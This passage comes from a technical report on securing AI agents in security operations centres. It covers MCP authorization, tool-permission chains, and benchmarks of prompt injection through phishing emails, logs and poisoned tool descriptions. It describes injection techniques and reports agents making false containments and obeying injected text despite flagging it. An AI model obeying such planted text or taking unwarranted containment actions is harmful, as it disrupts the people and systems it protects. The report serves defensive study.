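| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a metadata document |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer if the reply contains one, and dynamic client registration is deprecated |

The issuer check stops a mix-up attack. An agent may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send the attacker a code that an honest server issued. The one-time secret does not prevent this, because the client sends it to the attacker along with the code. Since July, the client must compare the issuer in the reply with the one it recorded, and stop if they differ. But authorization servers are only recommended, not required, to include the issuer. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds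 without the check. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the issuer mandatory. The July revision also forbids clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server at another.

Dynamic client registration let any program register itself as a client, which suited desktop applications that connect to servers their developers have never heard of. It also let attackers carry out step 2 of the proxy attack. Its replacement is a document hosted at a web address that the client's developer controls. The authorization server fetches the document to get the client's name and permitted return addresses, and can accept documents only from trusted domains. The document can't prove which program on a computer receives the authorization code, so malicious software on an analyst's laptop could still pose as the real client. A SOC that runs one agent doesn't need either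 method, because an administrator can register that client by hand.

Authorization is still optional in the July text, as it was in the June 2025 version of Model Context Protocol. Servers that run on the same computer as the client should take their credentials from the local environment instead of following the OAuth rules. The text recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them, and old clients can keep registering themselves until a future version removes the feature.

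### How many servers check their callers

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records from it with names, addresses and phone numbers.

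They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of them. This sample doesn't represent all OAuth servers, because it included only servers that offered dynamic registration, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, which are probably better protected.

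*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a later scan, audited 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers that use a fixed API key, so it isn't the share without authentication. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' data lacked OAuth, but the two studies found their servers in different ways. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without access controls.

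The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services on April 28 and more than 21,000 servers by May 6, but Censys had started scanning for them only on April 24, so much of the increase may reflect better coverage.

None of these studies covers servers inside company networks, where a SOC's EDR server belongs, or measures how well operators have adopted the July revision, but they show that many operators skip an optional check. A company should test its own servers by calling each one without a token, with an expired token and with a token issued for another server. All three calls should fail.

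### The NSA's information sheet

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released its MCP guidance on May 20 (NSA, 2026). The NSA concludes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, so safety depends on how carefully each team builds and configures its servers. The guidance refers to the November 2025 revision of MCP, and the July revision changed some of what the NSA criticizes.

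| NSA finding | After July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, and attackers can hijack sessions | Protocol sessions are gone. A server that uses handles such as `search_id` must still check who presents them |
| Servers can query clients and trigger actions, which opens new attack paths | A server can ask for something only while it handles a client's request |
| Many servers omit authentication | Still optional |
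| MCP has no way to exchange roles, such as "may read" or "may delete" | No roles added. Scopes come closest, and each server defines its own |
| No required rules for token expiry, renewal, revocation or reuse | Mostly unchanged, though clients must keep credentials separate for each issuer |
| A trusted server can gain new capabilities without approval | Unchanged |
| Many servers keep poor audit logs or none | No audit requirement, but there is now a common format for identifiers that link log entries across systems |

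If the agent's decision, the gateway's record and the EDR server's entry all carry the same linking identifier, a SOC investigator can trace a false containment back to the alert that caused it. The identifier doesn't prove who acted, though, because the client supplies it.

Besides its advice on tokens, NSA advises companies to choose maintained MCP projects and review their code, run servers locally when they handle private data, and group tools by the sensitivity of that data. Each tool should run in a sandbox, and a filtering proxy should control outgoing connections. Companies should also feed the logs into their SIEM, keep an inventory of servers and their versions, and regularly scan their networks for unapproved servers. NSA also suggests signing messages and giving them expiry times so that an attacker can't alter or replay them.

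The sheet doesn't rank or test this advice. Message signing is probably the hardest part for a SOC that relies on vendors' hosted servers, because the vendors would have to support a signature format that MCP doesn't define. The inventory and the network scans don't require vendors' cooperation, and they would also uncover unofficial response servers that an employee might connect to the agent.

### Permissions that become dangerous together

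A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can miss what the agent could do by using them in sequence. Suppose the agent is allowed to reset passwords, and the identity system sends each temporary password to the help desk as a ticket. If the agent can also read tickets, which looks harmless, it can sign in as any employee whose password it can reset.

Containment limits can fail in the same way. A company might withhold `isolate_device` but let the agent edit computers' tags, while an existing workflow isolates every computer tagged `infected`. The agent could then isolate any computer by adding that tag. No single server could detect the first of these problems, because the two calls go to different systems and each is within the agent's scope.

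Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for such combinations in the code of 10,121 MCP servers. In their main example, a server has one tool that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as file deletion, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then run the script with the first tool, which checks only the text of the command it receives.

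Their analysis produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. The reports come from an automated system that uses a language model, so they don't measure how common real flaws are. But in a sample from 100 servers, the researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 chains they tried. When they ran only the last step of those 19, none had the harmful effect, which confirms that the harm came from combining the tools.

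The study looked only for chains within one server. A SOC agent connects to at least five systems, and nobody seems to have measured chains across them. An agent can also combine data from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should classify the combined information and whether the user may see it. For example, an agent with access to payroll records and sign-in logs could summarize both for an analyst who isn't allowed to read either directly.

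A team can look for these problems by listing what each tool changes or reveals and which other tools could use that change or information. With 12 tools, a team can go through all 132 ordered pairs in an afternoon, although longer chains and tools such as Google's `execute_manual_action` make the list less complete. The usual remedy is to remove one of the two permissions or give them to separate agents with separate tokens. In the password example, the identity system could also send temporary passwords somewhere the agent can't read.

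### Checks in each server or at a gateway

A company can enforce its rules in each MCP server, at a gateway in front of all of them, or in both places. Checks such as the device comparison belong in the server, which has the most detailed information about its own system. But if the company has five servers from four vendors, it gets five sets of rules, some of which it can't change, and five logs in different formats.

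A gateway applies one policy to all calls and writes one log. It is also well placed to catch risky combinations of calls, such as a password reset and a ticket lookup, because it handles both. If the agent misbehaves, an analyst can cut it off from every system at once without waiting for tokens to expire.

The gateway also becomes a single point of failure. When it goes down, the company can either block the agent's calls, which leaves the agent unable to isolate anything, perhaps in the middle of an attack, or let the calls bypass the gateway unchecked. Blocking is normally safer, provided analysts can still work in the EDR console with their own accounts. Running several copies of the gateway protects against a crashed machine, and the stateless July revision makes this easier, but a faulty policy would reach every copy.

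An attacker who takes over the gateway may gain access to all the systems behind it, depending on how the gateway handles tokens. If the gateway only inspects and forwards traffic, the agent can use tokens meant for each final server, and the attacker gets the tokens that pass through, which work until they expire. If the gateway presents itself to the agent as one large MCP server, the tokens it receives are meant for the gateway itself, and the ban on passthrough forbids forwarding them. The gateway then needs its own credentials for every system, which makes it the most powerful deputy in the company. The NSA adds that security proxies that understand MCP are still maturing and advises caution with sensitive data.

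For containment, the company should check permissions at both the gateway and the server. The gateway can control whether the agent may call `isolate_device` and how many times an hour, while the server checks whether the device belongs to the alert. The servers should also refuse connections that don't come through the gateway, because otherwise anyone with a valid token can bypass it.

### A SOC with one agent for each phase

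*AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these limits into the structure of the SOC. The design has four agents, one each for monitoring, analysis, response and reporting. Each agent can reach only the tools for its phase, and a central host, the company's SOAR software, assigns work and passes results between them. A separate agent controls access to shared memory, such as past incidents and detection rules. A validation step checks important conclusions and actions against evidence or policy before they go forward, and any that fail go to an analyst.

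In the phishing case, the monitoring agent would assess the alert and the analysis agent would search the sign-ins. Only the response agent could isolate the laptop or reset the password. Malicious text in the phishing message could still mislead the monitoring agent, but that agent has no tool for resetting passwords.

Mitra and colleagues evaluated their design on paper by counting trust boundaries, the points where one component accepts input from another without independent verification. Their design has 56, which is 72% fewer than the 200 in a design where all four agents can use all 16 tools and every memory store. Much of the reduction comes from dividing the tools among the agents, since four agents with 16 tools each make 64 connections, while 16 tools divided among four agents make 16. A company that already limits its agents' tools would gain less.

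Mitra and colleagues also traced four attacks through the design and concluded that it would stop three within the first two steps. In one, a malicious alert makes the monitoring agent request higher privileges from the identity system, and the host rejects the call because that tool isn't on the agent's list. The design only partly limits the fourth, in which an attacker uses the reporting agent to pass false threat data to other organizations. They didn't test the attacks on a running system or measure how much time the validation steps add. They acknowledge that the central host is a single point of failure and that an attacker could target the validators too.

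Splitting the tools between agents doesn't stop one agent from passing a false conclusion to another. If hostile text leads the analysis agent to report wrongly that the payroll laptop is infected, the response agent receives a plausible request and has permission to carry it out. The most important open question about the design is whether the validation step would catch this. A simpler split, with one read-only agent for investigation and a separate component for containment, probably gives a company much of the benefit with fewer parts to secure.

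More agents also make it harder to record who acted. WorkOS notes that OAuth's on-behalf-of tokens work when one agent acts for a person, but that the problem remains unsolved when one agent starts another. In the four-agent design, an analyst's request passes through the host before it reaches the response agent. Until a standard covers such chains, the company's own software has to store the analyst's name with the case and attach it to each containment call.

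## Guarding against hostile text in alerts and tool output

Limited permissions help less if an attacker can get the agent to misuse the ones it has. A security agent is unusually exposed to this because its job is to read what attackers write. Attackers write the phishing emails, name the malware files, and choose the usernames that appear in the sign-in log when they guess passwords.

In a SOC, the victim's own logging delivers hostile text to the model, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. With most AI applications, an attacker has to place the text where the model will find it, such as on a web page. But a web request that probes for a flaw leaves a log entry, and an attacker without a password can include a sentence in that request aimed at the model that later reads the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage, where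 anyone who requests a file chooses the file name that the log records. Better logging doesn't help, because a good log preserves such strings exactly.

Emails give attackers even more room for hostile text. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), which draws on 3.8 million phishing emails, notes that they routinely contain text invisible to the recipient, added to evade detection. An agent that reads an email's source receives that text too.

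### Evidence, tool descriptions and servers that change

Hostile text can also come from the tools themselves, and the defenses depend on where it comes from.

| Source of the text | Who controls it | When the model reads it | Why a review can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, such as an email or log field | An outside attacker | During a case, through an honest tool | The tool and its description are fine |
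| A misleading tool description | The server's developer, or someone who has taken over the server | Before the model chooses a tool | The reviewer reads the tool's name and summary but not the full description |
| A server that changes later | The same people | After the company has approved the server | The server behaved well during the review |

A misleading tool description can affect how the model uses tools on other servers because the model reads all the descriptions together. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server made an AI application expose a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. A SOC that adds a third-party server to look up domain reputations therefore gives that server some influence over how the agent uses `isolate_device`.

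Microsoft (2026) describes a similar attack on a finance team's agent. An update to an approved tool changes only its description, adding an instruction to attach a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to each request. Every step looks authorized because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the company has approved the server. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the agent's own instructions. The fingerprint check described earlier would catch this change, but it would not catch a server that leaves its description unchanged and starts returning hostile text.

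### One hidden sentence in the phishing case

Suppose the email to employee7 contains a sentence in white on a white background, so that only the agent reads it.

The attacker may want the agent to miss the attack. The sentence could present the email as part of an approved training exercise, which is plausible because many companies send fake phishing messages to their staff. The agent might then skip the sign-in search, or dismiss the foreign sign-in as part of the exercise. Either way, it would close the alert and the attacker would stay in the account. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) lists this way of making an email seem harmless among the techniques that work against phishing detectors built on language models.

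The attacker may instead want the agent to contain the wrong device or account. The hidden sentence could blame the payroll laptop. If the agent isolates it, the payroll staff may be unable to stop a fraudulent payment, and the compromised laptop stays online. The sentence could also blame the account of the administrator who would lead the response.

The server would block the isolation of the payroll laptop by comparing the device with alert A-1093. But such a check fails if the attacker wrote the fields it relies on. Anyone can repeatedly enter an administrator's username and wrong passwords on a sign-in page until an alert names that account. If the agent responds by disabling the account, the attacker has locked out the administrator without injecting any instructions.

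The closest experimental evidence for this second harm comes from agents that run IT systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which crafted requests planted misleading monitoring data, and agents that read this data compromised their own server clusters.

### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often attacks through tools succeed. It combines 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding research papers, with 304 harmless tools and 405 hostile variants to create 2,000 attack cases. The tools actually run, and the benchmark checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether a file changed. Ten models were tested against five basic types of attack and seven combinations.

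| Basic attack | Average success, ten models | Success against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.50% | 98.75% |
| A tool's reply poses as a message from the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| A tool's reply reports a false error and demands another action | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| A tool's description contains instructions | 20.21% | 48.85% |
| An honest tool retrieves a document that contains instructions | 20.00% | 30.00% |

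Across all twelve types, attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time, with rates ranging from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The last row of the table is the closest to the phishing case, but every model's rate in it is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on only about twenty cases. In the study's example for the top row, the unneeded information is just the name of the language model, so that row is less alarming than it looks.

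Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Weaker models appear safer partly because a model that can't finish the user's task often can't finish the attacker's either. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, completed only 34% of the users' tasks under attack.

They also tested a defense, a separate model trained to detect risky tool use. It reduced the attacks' average success rate to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. The tradeoff was worst for GPT-5, whose completion rate dropped by 14 points while the attacks became only 4 points less successful.

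### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced the best-known models in that test, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. The best newer results are in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), which tested 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026. Each model ran in eleven agent frameworks (the software that runs the agent loop) and through a direct connection. Most attacks used misleading tool descriptions, and the usual goal was to send a secret file to an attacker.

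| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These rates aren't comparable with those of MCP Security Bench because the attacks differ, but they show that capable models can resist attacks well. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. A company should therefore check the particular model it plans to use rather than assume the latest version is safer.

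Claude Fable 5's rate excludes 68 runs that ended in errors because the provider's content filter refused them. The attacks used published techniques, so similar ones may have appeared in some models' training data. They were also the same for every model, whereas a real attacker can adapt the text and try again, at almost no cost per email. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the injection in writing and still made the harmful call. An analyst who finds such a warning in the log still has to check which calls followed it.

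None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms were descriptions that properly refer to another tool, as the `isolate_device` definition above refers to `find_device`. The attacks it missed included instructions in another language. The researchers filed five reports with the projects responsible, but the maintainers rejected all five, in several cases because they considered checking servers somebody else's job. For now, the company running the agent has to check the servers itself.

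### Testing a server with MCPShield

MCPShield is a layer between the agent and its MCP servers that checks the servers for misbehavior. Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield calls the server's tools with invented data, and a language model judges whether the results match the tools' descriptions. During a real call, MCPShield confines the server to permitted files and addresses and records what the server does. Afterward, it periodically compares the server's recent behavior with its earlier behavior to detect whether it has become hostile.

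*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence of the same name against 76 malicious servers, using six models: Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, GPT-4o-mini, MiniMax-M2.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents withstood 10.05% of the attacks on average without protection and 95.30% with MCPShield. No unprotected agent withstood any of the servers that changed after approval, while protected agents withstood 79% to 98% of them.

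MCPShield's false-positive rate depends heavily on the model. It wrongly rejected 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29% with Qwen3-235B, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the system avoids false positives. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rate with a current one could be quite different.

MCPShield also doesn't suit containment tools well. Its trial calls carry a flag marking them as mock calls, but a server that ignores the flag might isolate a real laptop, so a company should run these trials only in a test environment. A malicious server could also detect the flag and act harmlessly until the trial ends. The monitoring during a call works best when the company runs the server, which isn't possible with many vendors' hosted products. MCPShield evaluates servers, so it isn't designed to catch a hostile email returned by a legitimate email tool.

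### A proxy and a closed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) assume in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* that some hostile text will reach the model. Their system protects an agent attached to a combined SIEM and XDR platform. XDR, or extended detection and response, extends EDR to other sources such as networks and email, although this study used only data from individual computers. They assume the attacker can write to at least one log but hasn't compromised the central manager, the model or the analyst's computer.

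An alert passes through the system as follows:

1. The manager groups related events into an incident and removes sensitive details from the log excerpt.
2. A proxy built with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, asks a language model whether the text contains instructions from an attacker. If so, the main model never receives it.
3. The main model analyzes the incident and proposes actions from a list of six: block an IP address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script prepared in advance.
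4. The proxy checks the reply for personal data and for details of the company's network.
5. The manager checks that the action is on the list and that its argument has the right form, for example that an IP address is well formed. It then inserts the argument into a ready-made command.
6. Before running the command, the software checks that it starts a permitted program and contains no suspicious characters.

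The model never writes a command itself. Even if an injection succeeds completely, the attacker can influence only which of the six actions the model chooses and which target it picks.

The researchers tested the proxy with 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. They took 150 requests from three public collections, put them in realistic log entries, and disguised 50 of them further, for instance with look-alike letters or invisible characters. The model was Phi-4, a small open-weight model from 2024, running on one desktop-class machine.

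| Setup | Hostile inputs caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Full proxy after a fixed pattern filter | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, proxy only for suspicious inputs | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

The proxy is slow because each input that passes needs three model calls in a row. At the median speed, screening 3,000 alerts one at a time would take almost twelve hours, and an agent reads many pieces of text per alert. Koutidis and colleagues accept the delay for responses that already wait for a person, but rule out the proxy for anything immediate, such as approving a sign-in.

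The 94.5% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The three collections consist mainly of requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as for help with crimes. Those are easier to spot in a server log than a calm note claiming that an alert is a false alarm. The test measured only whether the system recognized hostile text, not whether the text would have changed an action.

A second test used 54 live alerts from three simulated attacks, which led to 41 proposed actions.

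| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's IP address | Nothing, even for an alert with injected text |
| A program giving the attacker remote control | 1 request to stop a process | The model took the process number from the wrong field |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's IP address | The model never proposed disabling the account |

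Every action needed a person's approval, and the researchers ran none of them, so the full path from proposal to execution remains untested. They report that the manager would have rejected the wrong process number because of its form. They also didn't model attacks spread over several log lines, and the proxy checks each request separately.

### What a closed list can't prevent

The closed list prevents actions that nobody approved in advance. An agent limited to these six actions can't change a firewall policy or create an administrator account, whatever instructions an email contains, unless one of the prepared scripts does so. This protection is the strongest part of the design because it doesn't depend on the model or on recognizing hostile text.

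The list of permitted actions doesn't prevent a permitted action against the wrong target. The address of the company's own VPN gateway passes the check because it has the same form as an attacker's address, but blocking it could cut off everyone who works from home. Koutidis and colleagues treat the four IP blocks in the account case as contained because blocking is on the list, but the attacker still has a working password and can sign in from another address. The list also doesn't protect against a missed attack, because it can't make an agent act.

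A company can reduce this risk by checking the target of each action. The server can keep a list of systems that the agent may never isolate or block, such as the VPN gateway and the servers that handle sign-ins. It can also compare the target with the alert, as in the laptop example, using only fields that an outsider can't write. Temporary blocks and hourly limits reduce the damage from harmful actions that pass these checks. The list of actions the agent may take should also be short. For example, an agent rarely needs permission to delete a file, because quarantining it stops it from running and preserves the evidence.

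### Filtering and labeling evidence

The best data on filters and labels for security logs come from Pandey and Bhujang, who put four kinds of injected text into synthetic logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini. The labeling defense put each field between tags and described the contents as untrusted in the model's instructions. The other two defenses added either a keyword filter or a fixed set of answers. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind of text in each setup.

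| Task | No defense | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a log entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarize an incident | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Averaged over all four kinds of hostile text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with fixed answers. This average makes the defenses look stronger than they are because it includes crude commands and fake encoded text, which almost never worked. An attacker would choose false claims of authority or text that imitates the structure of the log. The manipulated summaries usually left out the attack or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a monitor that only looks for wrong verdicts would miss most of them.

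GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, and it had no tools in this test. OpenSec, which the next section covers, tests injection against agents that can act. The ranking of defenses may also differ between models. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same prompt change had opposite effects on different models, so a company should repeat its injection tests whenever it changes models.

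Filters have a particular drawback in a SOC, where the hostile text is evidence. If a filter deletes the white sentence from the phishing email, the analyst loses a strong sign that somebody targeted the agent. The email tool should instead store the original, withhold the hidden part from the model and report that it exists:

```json
{
  "evidence_id": "ev-204",
  "source": "email_body",
  "written_by": "external_sender",
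  "hidden_text_found": true,
  "visible_text": "Your invoice is ready. Open the link to view it."
}
```

Filters that use the structure of the data may work better than keyword lists. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that such a filter blocked the attacks in an experiment on IT operations agents without hurting normal performance.

Labels are more useful when ordinary code acts on them. For example, the software can check the `written_by` field and keep an alert open if the agent's only evidence that it is harmless comes from an external sender. This requires the agent to cite the evidence for its verdict, as Pandey and Bhujang also recommend.

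### Separating the reader from the actor

Splitting the work between a read-only agent for investigation and a separate component for containment, as suggested earlier, also prevents the model that reads the email from isolating anything. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to investigate suspicious links. One opens the page in an isolated browser and saves the session as evidence that nobody can alter. The other checks that evidence against a list of known attack techniques and gives a verdict. A hostile page can't attack the second agent's computer or change its own content between visits, but the second agent may still read the attacker's text.

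As in the four-agent design, a false conclusion can still pass from one part to the other, and a free-form summary can carry the hidden sentence itself. NSA therefore advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the company has vetted the tool. A safer reading agent returns a few fixed fields, such as a verdict and an evidence number, and ordinary code looks up the device from the alert. No field can then carry the sentence about the payroll laptop. The sentence about the training exercise still works, because the attacker only needs to change the verdict from "malicious" to "benign".

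Preventing that kind of missed attack requires checks outside the model. The software can run the sign-in search for every phishing alert, whatever the agent concludes, and keep the alert open if it shows a sign-in from a new country. It can also look up the supposed exercise in the security team's schedule, which an outside attacker can't edit. SOCpilot's verifier, covered in the section on approvals, is another such check. These checks need engineering work for each type of alert, and they will send some harmless cases to analysts. A company that can't build them all at once should start with checks on the containment tools, then add checks on the agent's permission to close alerts.

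## Testing the agent before it may change anything

Checks on the containment tools limit the harm an agent can do, but a company also needs to know how often the agent would be wrong before letting it isolate a real laptop. High accuracy, meaning that the agent correctly classifies a large share of alerts as attacks or harmless activity, doesn't show that it is safe to act, because real attacks are rare and containing one takes more steps than recognizing it.

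### How an accurate agent can make mostly false containments

Suppose 1,000 alerts include 20 real attacks. The agent recognizes 19 of them, mistakes 5% of the harmless alerts for attacks, and contains everything it considers an attack.

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contains | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Agent dismisses | 1 | 931 | 932 |

The agent is right about 950 of the 1,000 alerts, but 49 of its 68 containments (72%) are false. Only 20 of the alerts are real, so even a 5% error rate on the 980 harmless ones produces more containments than the attacks do. For nine in ten containments to be correct, that error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

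Published error rates can be much higher than 5%. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognized 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alerts. Given the same 1,000 alerts, it would trigger containment for 19 attacks and about 261 harmless alerts. Its rejection rate is within the paper's 70% to 80% range for human analysts, but an analyst who wrongly suspects an attack usually investigates further before isolating anything.

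High accuracy can also hide missed attacks. The best of the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared dismissed 40.4% of attack alerts, but their figures imply that it judged 93% of all alerts correctly. An agent that dismissed every alert would have judged 82% correctly.

Errors also add up over a case. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets every step of a ten-step case right only about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and an agent sometimes corrects its own mistakes.

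### OpenSec and false containments

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether agents contain the right computers, domains and users during an attack. One language model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another computer, reads data and tries to send it out. Fixed rules restrict the attacker to valid moves at each stage. The agent under test can query logs, fetch emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user, and it finishes by submitting a report. The agent has 15 steps, and the attack continues unless the agent stops it.

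Ordinary code scores the calls the agent makes, so the agent gets no credit for writing that someone should isolate a computer. The agent earns one point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a false one. It also earns points for identifying details of the attack, and loses two points for each injection it falls for and a tenth of a point for each step.

Barnes started with four models and later published results for eight in a blog post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Each model had 40 episodes.

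| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false containment | Containments after a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% |
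| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% |

The first four rows show the original models, which made at least one false containment in 45% to 82.5% of their episodes. The last column gives the share of containment actions taken after the agent had retrieved trusted evidence about the target. For these four models, that share was at most 54.2%. An agent that skips this check may still isolate the right computer, but only by guessing correctly.

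The false containment rates count episodes, so they overstate how often individual containments were wrong. GPT-5.2 made about 0.45 false containments for each correct one, so roughly two-thirds of its containments were correct. It tended to mistakenly isolate the second computer on the attacker's path and block harmless domains, such as those of a billing system and an HR portal. All eight models began with nearly the same three calls whatever the scenario. Barnes suspects that they follow response routines learned in training and don't wait for evidence.

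Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low false containment rate partly because it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. In all 15, the attacker reached the last stage, the attempt to send data out. Sonnet 4.5 made a false containment in 18 of the other 25 episodes, or 72%. When only episodes with some containment are counted, GPT-5.2 Codex had the lowest rate, at 62%, and Kimi K2.5 had 86%, although Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 look equally cautious in the table.

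Every scenario also contained injected text. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7.5% of any model's episodes. Text that looked like part of the evidence, such as a fake security advisory or log entry, worked in 15% of episodes for three models and in 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that used several steps or languages worked at most 15% of the time. OpenSec counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a tool call containing something from the injected text, such as a domain name that appears nowhere else, so it can't detect an injection that persuades the agent to do nothing, like the sentence about a training exercise in the phishing case.

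### How far to trust the OpenSec figures

Forty episodes per model is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the false containment rate is about 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. The difference between these two models is probably real, but most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The number of scenarios is also unclear. The January version of the paper describes 40 test scenarios, all from the hardest level, which Barnes calls "standard". The later description has 60 scenarios, 20 at each of three levels, but still reports 40 standard-level episodes per model. Both can be true only if some scenarios ran twice or some episodes came from an easier level. If there were only 20 different scenarios, the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals above. The January version also gave higher false containment rates (72% to 97%)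 for the original four models.

Barnes didn't test human analysts, so nobody knows how many false containments a person would make in 15 steps. The score has no penalty for a missed attack because Barnes wanted to measure excessive action first. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, adds that the penalty for false containments stops at one point per type of action, so an agent that has isolated two wrong computers can isolate others without losing more points. A company that used this score to choose an agent could end up with one that contains everything or one that contains nothing.

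The settings may also have reduced the models' performance. Barnes limited replies to 600 tokens (short pieces of text) and didn't request extra reasoning, so Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 answered without it.

The newest of the eight models date from February 2026, and developers have since replaced all eight. The two newest Claude models checked evidence more often than the older ones but made more false containments, so a newer model isn't necessarily more restrained. Current models could still be much better, since later Claude models were much better at resisting injection in Shaikh and Montaruli's test.

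### SecRespond and unfinished repairs

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after an attacker has broken in. The researchers attacked ten computers over a real network, using a mix of attacks based on 372 real cases. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, while the rest left only traces such as changed files. Each agent received a copy of a computer's disk, the alerts and the results of security scans, and had to write reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the damage.

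Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. Three language models graded each agent's reports on every checkpoint, giving up to three points for detecting the problem and up to two for the repair plan. A human expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores, and the expert's scores closely matched theirs.

All 23 models in the July study scored higher on detection than on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. No model found and repaired everything on any of the ten computers. The plans usually began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out later ones, such as changing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the company's own service still worked.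 In the phishing case, an agent that plans this way might isolate the laptop but leave the attacker signed in to the account.

The models were also weaker at finding persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker back in after a restart or cleanup. They averaged 58.8% on these, compared with 75.4% on malicious files, programs and addresses. A conventional scanner scored only 2.1% on persistence mechanisms.

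The agents in SecRespond only wrote plans and every computer had been compromised, so the study can't measure false containments.

### Good classification and incomplete investigations

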